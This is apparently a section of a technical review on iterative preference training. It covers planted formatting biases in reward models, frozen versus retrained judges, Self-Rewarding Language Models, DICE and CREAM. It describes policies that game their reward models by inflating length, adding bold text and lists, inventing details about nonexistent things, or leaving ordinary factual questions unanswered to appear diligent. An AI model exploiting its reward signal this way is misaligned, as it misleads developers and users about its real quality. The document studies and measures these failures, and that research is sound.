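The bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ assumes a fixed distribution of responses and fixed judges. Afrin and Shihab extend it to a search in which each new response depends on earlier scores, as when a program keeps revising whichever answer has scored highest. The extension holds only if, at each step, the averaged error still has a mean of zero and no more than the assumed spread, given the earlier steps. A policy in training can break this condition because it moves towards responses the judges overrate, where the error is no longer zero on average.

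The correlation can also change. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked how pairs of reward models ranked new summaries during reinforcement learning. Agreement fell as training went on, especially between models with different pretraining, so averaging could reduce some of the new errors. The summaries also grew longer, which was an error the models shared. An effective number measured in round one may therefore be wrong by round four, even if the judges stay frozen.

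The guarantee does not cover a policy and judges that change together. Under self-judging, each round of training can alter the size and correlation of the judges' errors. If all members of an ensemble learn from the same selected responses, their errors may become more alike, which would reduce the disagreement that developers could have used to detect those errors.

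## Outside reward models over several rounds: frozen and retrained

A frozen reward model has the same flaws in every round, and training on fresh responses helps the policy exploit them faster. Retraining the reward model between rounds can remove those flaws if the new labels are correct.

### A planted preference for bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately trained a format bias into a reward model. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several scored responses to each, and removed every response that contained the format they wanted to study. Then they added a few pairs of responses that were identical except for the format, always marking the formatted one as better. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3 on the mixture. To measure its bias, they used 200 new pairs per format,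 again differing only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted response about half the time.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The last row corresponds to at most about 500 pairs. For the policy experiments, the researchers gave one reward model both preferences, and it then scored bold text higher in 83% of the test pairs and lists higher in 80%.

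The policy began as a Llama 3 model that had been trained only to imitate example answers and rarely used bold. In offline DPO, it wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts before training began, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each five. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote the responses in each round. The reward model scored the same number of responses in both cases. A third policy was trained with PPO, which samples new responses throughout training. The table shows the percentage of each policy's responses with bold text and lists, its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and its accuracy on GSM8K.

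| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO produced bold text more than six times as often as offline DPO. After one round, the iterative policy was about as biased as the offline policy, despite training on a third as many pairs. Further pairs from the old policy therefore added little bias, and most of the increase came in the rounds with new responses.

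The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose in every round, so the benchmark would not have alerted developers to a problem. Some of that gain may come from formatting, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it preferred the bold version of otherwise identical responses 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The small rise on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong, suggests that the iterative policy didn't get worse at mathematics while it was being trained to score higher on the reward model.

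Such a preference can arise without being planted. The iterative policy from *RLHF Workflow* started from the same model and trained against a reward model whose training data had no planted pairs, and it used bold in 41.5% of its responses.

### Why fresh responses find a fixed flaw faster

The policy can learn about bold text only from prompts where some of its responses have it and others don't. Assuming that responses are independent, a set of five includes at least one with bold about 1.8% of the time when 0.37% of responses contain it, and 19% of the time when 4.2% do. In offline DPO, the share of such sets stays at 1.8% until training ends, whereas in iterative DPO it rises to 19% in round two.

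The same effect can be written as a formula. Let $f$ be 1 if a response has the format and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the share of responses that have it, and suppose the reward model adds a bonus $b$ for it that is unrelated to anything else it scores. A small training step of size $\eta$ multiplies each response's probability by roughly $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The share then changes by

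$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(f, r) = \eta\, b\, p(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0037 at the start, 0.040 when $p$ is 4.2%, and 0.197 when $p$ is 26.9%. The bonus stays the same, but its effect per step grows to 11 times and then 53 times its initial size.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this covariance rule with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They added preferences to eight reward models, for or against headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. After 200 steps, the rule had correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82% of the variation in their size. These results exclude two of the reward models, under which many responses grew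 until they hit the length limit.

The forecasts stayed accurate longer for some purposes than for others. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance almost perfectly ranked the planted reward models by how much they would widen the gap between the training score and the gold reward, but by step 200 the ranking had reversed. The covariance describes the policy's current responses, so it changes as they change.

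Iterative DPO often has a second accelerator, because each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. If every round reaches its optimum against the same reward, then $\pi_k \propto \pi_{k-1}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and substituting each round into the next gives

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\, e^{k r/\beta}$$

Three rounds with a penalty of strength $\beta$ therefore end where one round with a penalty of $\beta/3$ would. Zhang and colleagues updated the reference this way in their iterative runs, so fresh responses may not account for the whole difference from offline DPO. PPO normally keeps a fixed reference and still amplified the bias, but its KL coefficient was 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

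Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved that loops which update both the responses and the reference model can become unstable even when the preferences are accurate. They studied IPO, a relative of DPO. The policy can collapse onto very few responses if the preferences form a strong, consistent ranking, or oscillate forever if they are cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Weaker updates, or less reliance on the policy's own samples, can prevent both problems.

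Training on fresh responses helps when the reward model is accurate. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), the reward model used for training also defined the true preferences, so it had no errors to exploit. Training on fresh responses beat offline training in every comparison, with models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### Later evidence on frozen judges

The Llama 3 experiments are now two years old and used models far weaker than those of late 2026, but later work has found the same pattern. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against frozen reward models without planting an exploit, and measured how much of the rise in score was not confirmed by a stronger gold reward. When the policy and reward model both came from the Qwen family, formatting accounted for 35% of this unconfirmed gain by step 600.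 Picking the best of up to 256 responses from the starting policy showed no such formatting effect, which indicates that the policy learned the exploit during training.

Policies learned different behaviour from different reward models. Two reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs, but one overrated confident detail and the other overrated displays of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, policies trained against the first invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against the second invented details much less often, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

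The researchers also checked three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. In all three, the share of responses with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during the DPO stage. It stayed flat in the next stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify.

Length can grow in the same way. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using a frozen 34-billion-parameter reward model. Responses became about four times as long as the starting model's and contained much meaningless repetition. Their win rate against GPT-4 was 57.6%, but 45.5% after a correction for length. A length penalty in rounds two and three kept responses about as long as GPT-4's and raised the corrected win rate to 50.5%. Developers can design such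 a penalty only for a flaw they already know about.

Developers can also keep the reward model frozen and occasionally override its scores. In the Qwen runs, Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the scores of randomly chosen responses with the gold reward, minus a penalty if the frozen model had overrated the response by too much. They varied how often they checked while keeping the average penalty constant. Checking 20% of responses with a mild penalty produced policies that beat the starting model 71.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% without checks. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave only 67.2%, probably because a few very large penalties made the training signal too erratic.

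### Retraining the reward model

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining the reward model in every round. Their 410-million-parameter policy began as a supervised model, trained only to imitate example answers. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the policy's new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Each new proxy reward model started from the same checkpoint, and the policy trained against it with PPO. The proxies had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others. The researchers ran one version with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

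The KL penalty was very low, which let the policy move hundreds of nats from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, though most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained in the fourth round with every method.

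The improvement arises because the policy after round one produces responses that exploit the first reward model, the bad ones get low gold rewards, and the second reward model is trained on those labels. But each round corrects only the errors that the previous policy exposed, so the next policy can still exploit others. Wolf and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two drifted apart again once the policy had moved far enough.

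They add that nothing guarantees the process will stabilise. At a stable point, the reward model would stay the same after developers trained a policy against it and retrained it on that policy's responses. The standard proof that repeated retraining reaches such a point assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses, but PPO can turn a small change in reward into a very different policy.

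### Old labels and old reward models

By round four, developers have four sets of labels and four reward models. Wolf and colleagues compared reward models trained on the latest labels only, on all labels pooled, and on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Pooling worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of pooling's benefit probably came from having 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000.

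More data also helped the larger models that Wang, Du and colleagues trained. When their reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the unconfirmed share of the score gain fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

Pooling is already the usual formulation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), for example, defines each round's data as everything collected so far plus the new pairs. The main drawback of pooling is that training the reward model takes longer every round. Where new labels are too expensive, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining in stages on the old comparisons, with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to write. However, reweighting cannot supply labels for kinds of responses that are missing from the old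 data.

Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping the old labels. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far gave no significant gain over using the latest one, and averaging their parameters made little difference either. Unlike the ensembles in the previous section, whose members were trained on the same labels, these combined models trained on responses from different policies. The older models had not been trained on responses like the current policy's.

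Suppose that, after training on the round-four labels, the latest reward model scores the mistaken Moon response B at −1 and the correct response A at 0.5. Three older models still score B at 1.5 and A at 0.5. The mean is 0.875 for B and 0.5 for A, so the ensemble still ranks the mistaken response higher. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, gives B −1 and A 0.5 and so ranks them correctly. But it would also mark down a good response of a new kind if any older model underrated it.

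With 160-million-parameter reward models, the mean and the worst-case rule improved more than any other method and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater capacity, which probably helps them extrapolate better, so an old reward model makes smaller errors on responses it wasn't trained on.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

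Each round can start training from the supervised model or from the policy the previous round produced. A third option is to start from an average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters.

Restarting the policy each round was the safest option because it removed any flaws the policy had learned, while the labels that exposed those flaws stayed in the reward model's training data. Continuing from the latest policy was the riskiest. After that policy overoptimised again in round two, its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same sampling of past labels but restarted each time improved in every round. The parameter average also improved steadily, especially with larger reward models, but it could not correct the seeds with severe failures.

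Recovery also depends on the policy still writing some better responses. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when nearly all responses have a fault or when hardly any do. If a policy makes the Moon mistake in 99% of its answers, two independent answers differ on that point only about 2% of the time, so 1,000 similar instructions yield about 20 pairs from which the policy's next judge could learn to reject the mistake. Wolf and colleagues observed this kind of loss of variety in the policies that kept training.

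Restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because every round must relearn what the last one had achieved. It also fails if the fault has entered the new model's training data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

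### When retraining makes things worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce the errors it is meant to fix, even with correct labels in every round. The policy determines which responses the reward model learns from. If the reward model is too simple to score every response correctly, fitting it to those responses can make it score others incorrectly, and the policy then moves towards the new errors.

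They demonstrated this in a simulation where a "response" is a point in a ten-dimensional space and true quality has a single peak. The reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent samples. The policy approached the peak, then drifted away. Giving the reward model more capacity made this drift much less likely.

Their remedy relies on how scores change during retraining. If a reward model takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on a response $y$ with true quality $U(y)$, its score changes by about

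$$r_{t+1}(y) - r_t(y) \approx -\eta\,\big(r_t(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla r_t(y) \rVert^2$$

where the last factor measures how strongly the score depends on the model's parameters. An overrated response loses score and an underrated one gains it, so comparing two successive reward models gives a clue to which responses are overrated, without any access to true quality. Gauthier and colleagues used a version of this for pairs to adjust the scores in a loop with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. The result beat ordinary retraining in 54.6% of the comparisons that had a winner, and almost half of all comparisons were ties. A version that consulted the true preferences won 63.2%. These figures show that the correction helped, but they do not show that the ordinary loop had got worse over time.

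The two papers are compatible. The simulated reward model retained only its last 50 samples, whereas the most successful loop in Wolf and colleagues' experiments kept every label and restarted the policy. Larger reward models helped in both papers.

### How far the small experiments generalise

The exact figures come from a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Even the ranking of methods is uncertain, since ensembles of old reward models performed poorly at 70 million parameters but were competitive at 160 million. The benefit of more labels is better supported, because it also appeared in other experiments with larger models. The advantage of restarting depends more on the setting. A weak KL penalty and weak reward models made severe overoptimisation likely, and restarting would help less if a developer stopped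 each round before quality declined.

The labels are a bigger limitation than the size of the models. In every round they came from the gold reward model that also measured success, which applied one consistent standard that training the policy could not alter. The experiments therefore show that a loop can correct its reward model when it receives new, correct labels each round. But Zhang and colleagues found that people comparing chatbots favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, so a reward model retrained on human choices would learn the same bias every round.

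## Self-Rewarding Language Models: three rounds with Llama 2 70B

A loop that retrains its reward model on correct labels can fix its errors, but it needs new labels in every round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without such labels after the start. They trained one model both to answer prompts and to judge answers, then let it learn from its own scores. They argued that human comparisons limit how good a frozen reward model can become, whereas a judge that improves along with the policy might exceed that limit.

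### How the loop works

The experiment began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained on text. The human input came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with several responses that people wrote and ranked. The researchers made two training sets from it, and used one, which contained 3,200 prompts with their highest-ranked responses, to train the model to answer prompts.

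The other set taught the model to judge responses. To build it, the researchers took a version of the model trained only on the 3,200 answers and had it score other responses that people had already ranked, explaining each score in words. They kept these judgements only where the scores put the responses in the same order as people had. They also threw out some judgements with a score of 4, which was by far the most common score. That left 1,630 judgements for training and 541 for testing.

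Supervised training on both sets produced the first model, M1. Each later model came from the same steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy, now acting as judge, scores each response three times from 0 to 5, and the three scores are averaged.
4. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
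5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

M1 labelled the 3,964 pairs used to train M2, and M2 labelled the 6,942 pairs used to train M3. The paper describes three iterations, but only two used self-judged pairs because M1 was trained solely on supervised examples.

Despite its name, the loop also relied on outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which generated the prompts, had been trained on more than a million human annotations. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints during training to determine when each run should stop.

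### The scoring prompt

The judge's written instructions award one point for each condition that a response meets:

| Point | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | It is relevant and gives some information |
| 2 | It deals with a substantial part of the question |
| 3 | It answers the basic elements in a useful way |
| 4 | It answers directly and comprehensively, is well organised and reads like an AI assistant's work |
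| 5 | It fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous |

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total. With this prompt, the model trained only on the 3,200 answers ordered 65.1% of response pairs as people had, compared with 26.6% under an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one.

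None of the conditions requires the response to be true, although "expert knowledge" comes close. The long, mistaken Moon response could score 5, 4 and 5, for an average of 4.67, while the short, correct one scores 3, 4 and 3, for an average of 3.33. The mistaken response would then become the chosen one. Averaging three scores reduces random variation and makes ties rarer, but it does not remove the model's consistent bias toward thorough, tidy text.

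The loop depended on the human-checked judgements. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the scores mostly converged on 4, and the same number of prompts yielded only 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The resulting models still improved on the supervised baseline but fell well behind M2 and M3. The rejected responses also mattered. Adding 11,254 responses with a perfect score to the supervised training, without rejected responses for contrast, brought no improvement.

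### What improved and what got worse

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Responses scored 5 that people ranked first (%) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Average length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
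| Factual questions, Natural Questions (%) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge. M3 scored higher than Claude 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On 256 other prompts, GPT-4 preferred M3 to M2 47.7% of the time and M2 to M3 12.5% of the time; the rest were ties.

The rise in agreement with human rankings was the more surprising result, because the researchers added no judging examples after M1 and the self-made pairs rarely looked like judging tasks. They explain it by treating judging as a form of instruction following, in which the model reads criteria and applies them to a text. A model that gets better at following instructions should therefore judge better, which gives the next model better pairs to learn from.

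The measurements support this argument only modestly. Training on the human-checked judgements raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two self-judged rounds together added 3.0 percentage points. The 541 test judgements cover about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs, so each figure near 80% has a standard error of almost 2 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because every model was tested on the same pairs. The drop from 44.3% to 43.2% in the third row is also too small to mean much on its own.

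More seriously, the test used answers written by people, whereas the judge in the loop scores the policy's answers, which by M3 were more than twice as long as M1's. The judge could stay accurate on human answers while increasingly overrating traits the policy picked up in training.

Scores on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions, which have fixed answers and so don't depend on a judge's taste, fell in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts had little to do with such tasks and that other kinds of preference training have caused similar losses. M3 stayed slightly above the base model's 56.80% on GSM8K, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not fall. Overoptimisation would produce this combination of rising judged quality and falling accuracy, but so would ordinary forgetting.

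### How a preference for length feeds itself

The judge could have learned to prefer long answers from the human rankings. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) compared the lengths of the two top-ranked responses to each prompt in 3,200 Open Assistant pairs. People had preferred the longer response in 1,894 pairs and the shorter one in 1,083. The responses in the other 223 pairs differed by less than ten words. A judge that always picked the longer response would agree with people on about 64% of the pairs with a clear difference in length. That is close to the model's 65.1% before it learned to judge, but well below M3's 81.7%.

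The covariance rule that described the spread of bold text also applies to length. Suppose the judge's reward $r$ is a measure of quality unrelated to length, plus a bonus $c$ for every character. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the average length $L$ by about

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[L] \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(L, r) = \eta\, c\, \operatorname{Var}(L)$$

Length keeps growing as long as $c$ is positive and the responses to a prompt differ in length. Growth speeds up if lengths vary more as responses get longer. If the spread in length is proportional to the average length, doubling the average makes length grow four times as fast. The judge does not have to change for this to happen, since length also grew under a frozen reward model. Under self-judging, $c$ may also rise as the model trains on long responses.

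The Llama results do not show whether that happened. Response length grew by 460 characters in the first self-judged round and by 1,000 in the second, but the second round had 75% more pairs. Growth per thousand pairs rose only from about 116 characters to 144, and a judge with a constant preference could easily produce that rise.

Responses can also get shorter over training. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays, using a separate model as the judge. The judge chose the shorter response in 68% of the pairs on which its verdict was consistent. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank from 237 characters to 75, although the prompts asked for about 300.

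### DICE and its length correction

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, directly measured the preference for length in another self-judging loop. Their method, DICE, starts with a model that has already had one round of DPO and judges responses by that model's implicit reward instead of a written verdict. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form the preference pair.

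In the first round, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. The original preference data had almost no such imbalance, so the model had not simply copied it from the labels. The imbalance may arise partly because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, so a slight average advantage per token adds up to more in a longer response.

Chen and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for length:

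$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{k}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\pi_{k-1}$ is the reference model it was trained from, and $|y|$ is the length of the response in characters. To set $\alpha$, they searched for the value that brings the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses closest to zero:

$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big] \Big|$$

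The search gave $\alpha^* = 0.023$, so a response 100 characters longer than another needs an implicit reward at least 2.3 higher to rank above it. The average length difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21.

The table shows the effect of one round on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Before that round, Zephyr had a win rate of 10.71% on AlpacaEval 2 and a length-controlled win rate of 12.69%. The length-controlled rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

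| Penalty $\alpha$ | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.37 | 13.32 |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.31 | 18.88 |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.08 | 14.40 |

Without a penalty, the win rate rose by 4.66 points but by only 0.63 after correcting for length, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came with longer responses. The balanced pairs produced a real gain on both measures, while doubling the penalty made the responses too short.

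The figure of 1,031 characters does not apply to Yuan and colleagues' judge. When Chen and colleagues tried the five-point prompt on their own models, the best value of $\alpha$ was zero, meaning that adding a length penalty would not have balanced the lengths any better. Llama 2 70B may have behaved differently, since its responses did get longer, but nobody has shown that its written scores favoured length as strongly as DICE's implicit rewards did.

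Balancing the average length also leaves other causes of length change in place. In Qian's experiment, balancing lengths across the whole data set did not prevent the collapse. Even training on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters made the essays shorter, because the judge favoured a conversational style and conversational text tends to be brief.

A length penalty can also push the policy towards a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a frozen reward model and added a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left both at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues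 also proved that developers cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a correction has removed a bias or replaced it with another, even if they know the true quality of those responses. They have to examine the newly trained policy's own responses, and check for other faults as well as the one they set out to fix.

### How strong the evidence is

The self-rewarding results come from one model in one setting, and Yuan and colleagues called them preliminary. They expected the improvement to level off in practice and left open whether the policy could learn to exploit its own judge.

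Their main evaluator was also sensitive to length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked several models for either concise or detailed answers and compared the win rates. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, against its own ordinary answers. Claude 2.1 scored 9.2% and 24.4%, a bigger gap than that between M1 and M3. Yuan and colleagues reported only the uncorrected win rate because the length-controlled version appeared three months later. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo's responses, M1's were about half as long and M3's were about a quarter longer, so some of the gain probably reflects length, though how much is unknown.

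The human evaluation is consistent with GPT-4's verdicts. Three of the paper's authors compared each model with the supervised baseline on 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which response, and later models won by wider margins. But people, like GPT-4, tend to favour longer answers, so neither comparison separates quality from length.

Tasks with fixed answers avoid that difficulty. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the original method with mathematics models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. Over three self-judged rounds, the larger model's average on six benchmarks went from 57.1% to 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8%. The last drop came mostly from six problems on two small competition sets, and scores on the larger benchmarks barely moved. The method brought no steady gain and did no clear harm. Poor scoring is a likely reason, since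 GPT-4o agreed with people only 32% of the time when it scored whole solutions, against 88% when it compared individual steps.

As of late 2026, Llama 2 70B and the models it beat are several generations old, and later work is more useful for judging whether such loops keep improving. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *CREAM* that gains in 7-billion-parameter models can fade after a few rounds. DICE got worse in its third round despite its length correction. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 20.71% to 14.02% with Zephyr and from 27.55% to 20.61% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the five-point judge, the Llama 3 result also fell, from 21.80% to 16.86%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the decline.

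Small models do not always decline, however. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also trains the judge, tested ordinary self-rewarding as a baseline on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The baseline used new prompts in each round and favoured shorter responses when scores were close. Over four rounds, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.93% to 35.49%, while the average response stayed at about 2,000 characters.

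## CREAM: why a model's own labels reinforce its mistakes

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed CREAM (consistency-regularised self-rewarding language model) as a remedy for the fading of self-rewarding gains in small models. They argue that the gains fade because the loop treats all of the model's labels as certain, even on pairs the model can barely tell apart, and the resulting errors build up from round to round.

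Small models are poor at scoring responses in writing. When Wang and colleagues used a scoring prompt with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell by 2.6 percentage points in one round. They therefore label pairs by implicit reward in their main loop, as DICE does.

### How the loop confirms its own labels

Each round has a labelling step and a learning step. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, with the initial model as the reference. The labelling step keeps the parameters fixed and marks $y_1$ as the chosen response if $m \geq 0$, and $y_2$ otherwise. The learning step keeps these labels fixed and uses DPO to update the parameters, increasing the implicit reward of the chosen response relative to the other.

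If the implicit margin in the Moon example is 0.2 in favour of B, the mistaken response, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a confidence in B of $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%. Labelling B as chosen gives a DPO loss of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for A, so the labelling step chooses B. Training on that label then raises the margin, although it adds no new information about the Moon. Confidence in B rises to 73% at a margin of 1.0 and 98% at 4.0. The loss keeps falling towards zero but does not reach it at any finite margin.

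The loss on any self-labelled pair is $\log(1 + e^{-|m|})$, where $m$ is the model's margin. A training step on that pair makes $|m|$ larger, so it never changes the margin's sign. The loss does not depend on the correct order of the two responses. Two models with margins of equal size and opposite sign on every pair would have identical losses, although one would be right wherever the other was wrong. Labels that match the model's margins are therefore a fixed point. Relabelling the same pairs gives the same labels, and more training makes the model more confident in them.

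External labels can correct the policy because DPO updates it most on pairs where the label contradicts the policy's ranking. Self-generated labels can't provide this correction because they always match the ranking of the policy that produced them.

Training on other pairs can still correct a wrong sign, because the model uses the same parameters for all pairs. If the model orders most astronomy answers correctly, training on them may make B less probable and reverse its margin, but if it orders most of them wrongly, training spreads the mistake. Most loops also use new prompts in each round, so the error that persists is usually a tendency, such as favouring confident explanations, rather than the label on one pair.

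### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that the two-step loop converges. Write $L(\theta, z)$ for the loss with parameters $\theta$ and labels $z$. The labelling step picks the labels with the lowest loss for the current parameters, and the learning step picks the parameters with the lowest loss for those labels. Neither step can raise the loss:

$$L(\theta_t, z_t) \ge L(\theta_t, z_{t+1}) \ge L(\theta_{t+1}, z_{t+1})$$

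A sequence that never rises and cannot fall below zero must approach some limit. (The printed proof calls zero an upper bound, but the argument needs a lower one.)

The theorem concerns only the value of the loss. In the Moon example, the loss approaches zero while the margin keeps growing, so the parameters may never converge. The proof does not use true preferences, so it also holds for a model that starts with every label wrong. The inequalities also assume that the pairs stay the same, but the real loop samples new responses in each round, and the loss on those can be higher.

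### Soft labels

CREAM makes the labels less certain. Let $m$ now be the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Wang and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss that penalises confidence in either order:

$$-\log \sigma(m) + \lambda\big[-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

The labelled order now has weight $1+\lambda$ and the reverse order has weight $\lambda$. Dividing by their sum, $1 + 2\lambda$, gives a soft-label loss:

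$$\mathcal{L}_C = -C \log \sigma(m) - (1-C)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad C = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

When $\lambda = 0$, $C$ is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. As $\lambda$ grows, $C$ falls towards one half. (The paper's text misprints the value of $C$ at $\lambda = 0$ as 0, probably because its appendix defines $C$ the other way round.)

The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - C$. Training raises the margin while the model's confidence is below $C$ and lowers it while the confidence is above $C$. It stops at

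$$m^* = \log \frac{C}{1-C}$$

This limit is about 1.0 for $C = 0.73$ and 2.4 for $C = 0.92$. In the Moon example, a soft label of 0.73 cuts the initial push towards B from 0.45 to 0.18 and stops the margin at 1.0. This limits the error but doesn't correct it, since the model's confidence in the mistaken response still rises from 55% to 73%.

Giving every pair a smaller weight in ordinary DPO would not limit the margin in this way, because the loss would still fall as the margin grew. Wang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25 and 0.5 on Llama 3. After two self-labelled rounds, average accuracy was 81.3% and 81.1%, compared with 83.4% for CREAM.

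### Consistency between rounds

The value of $C$ comes from comparing the current model with its predecessor. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and both models rank all five by implicit reward. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, then measures how similar the two rankings are:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

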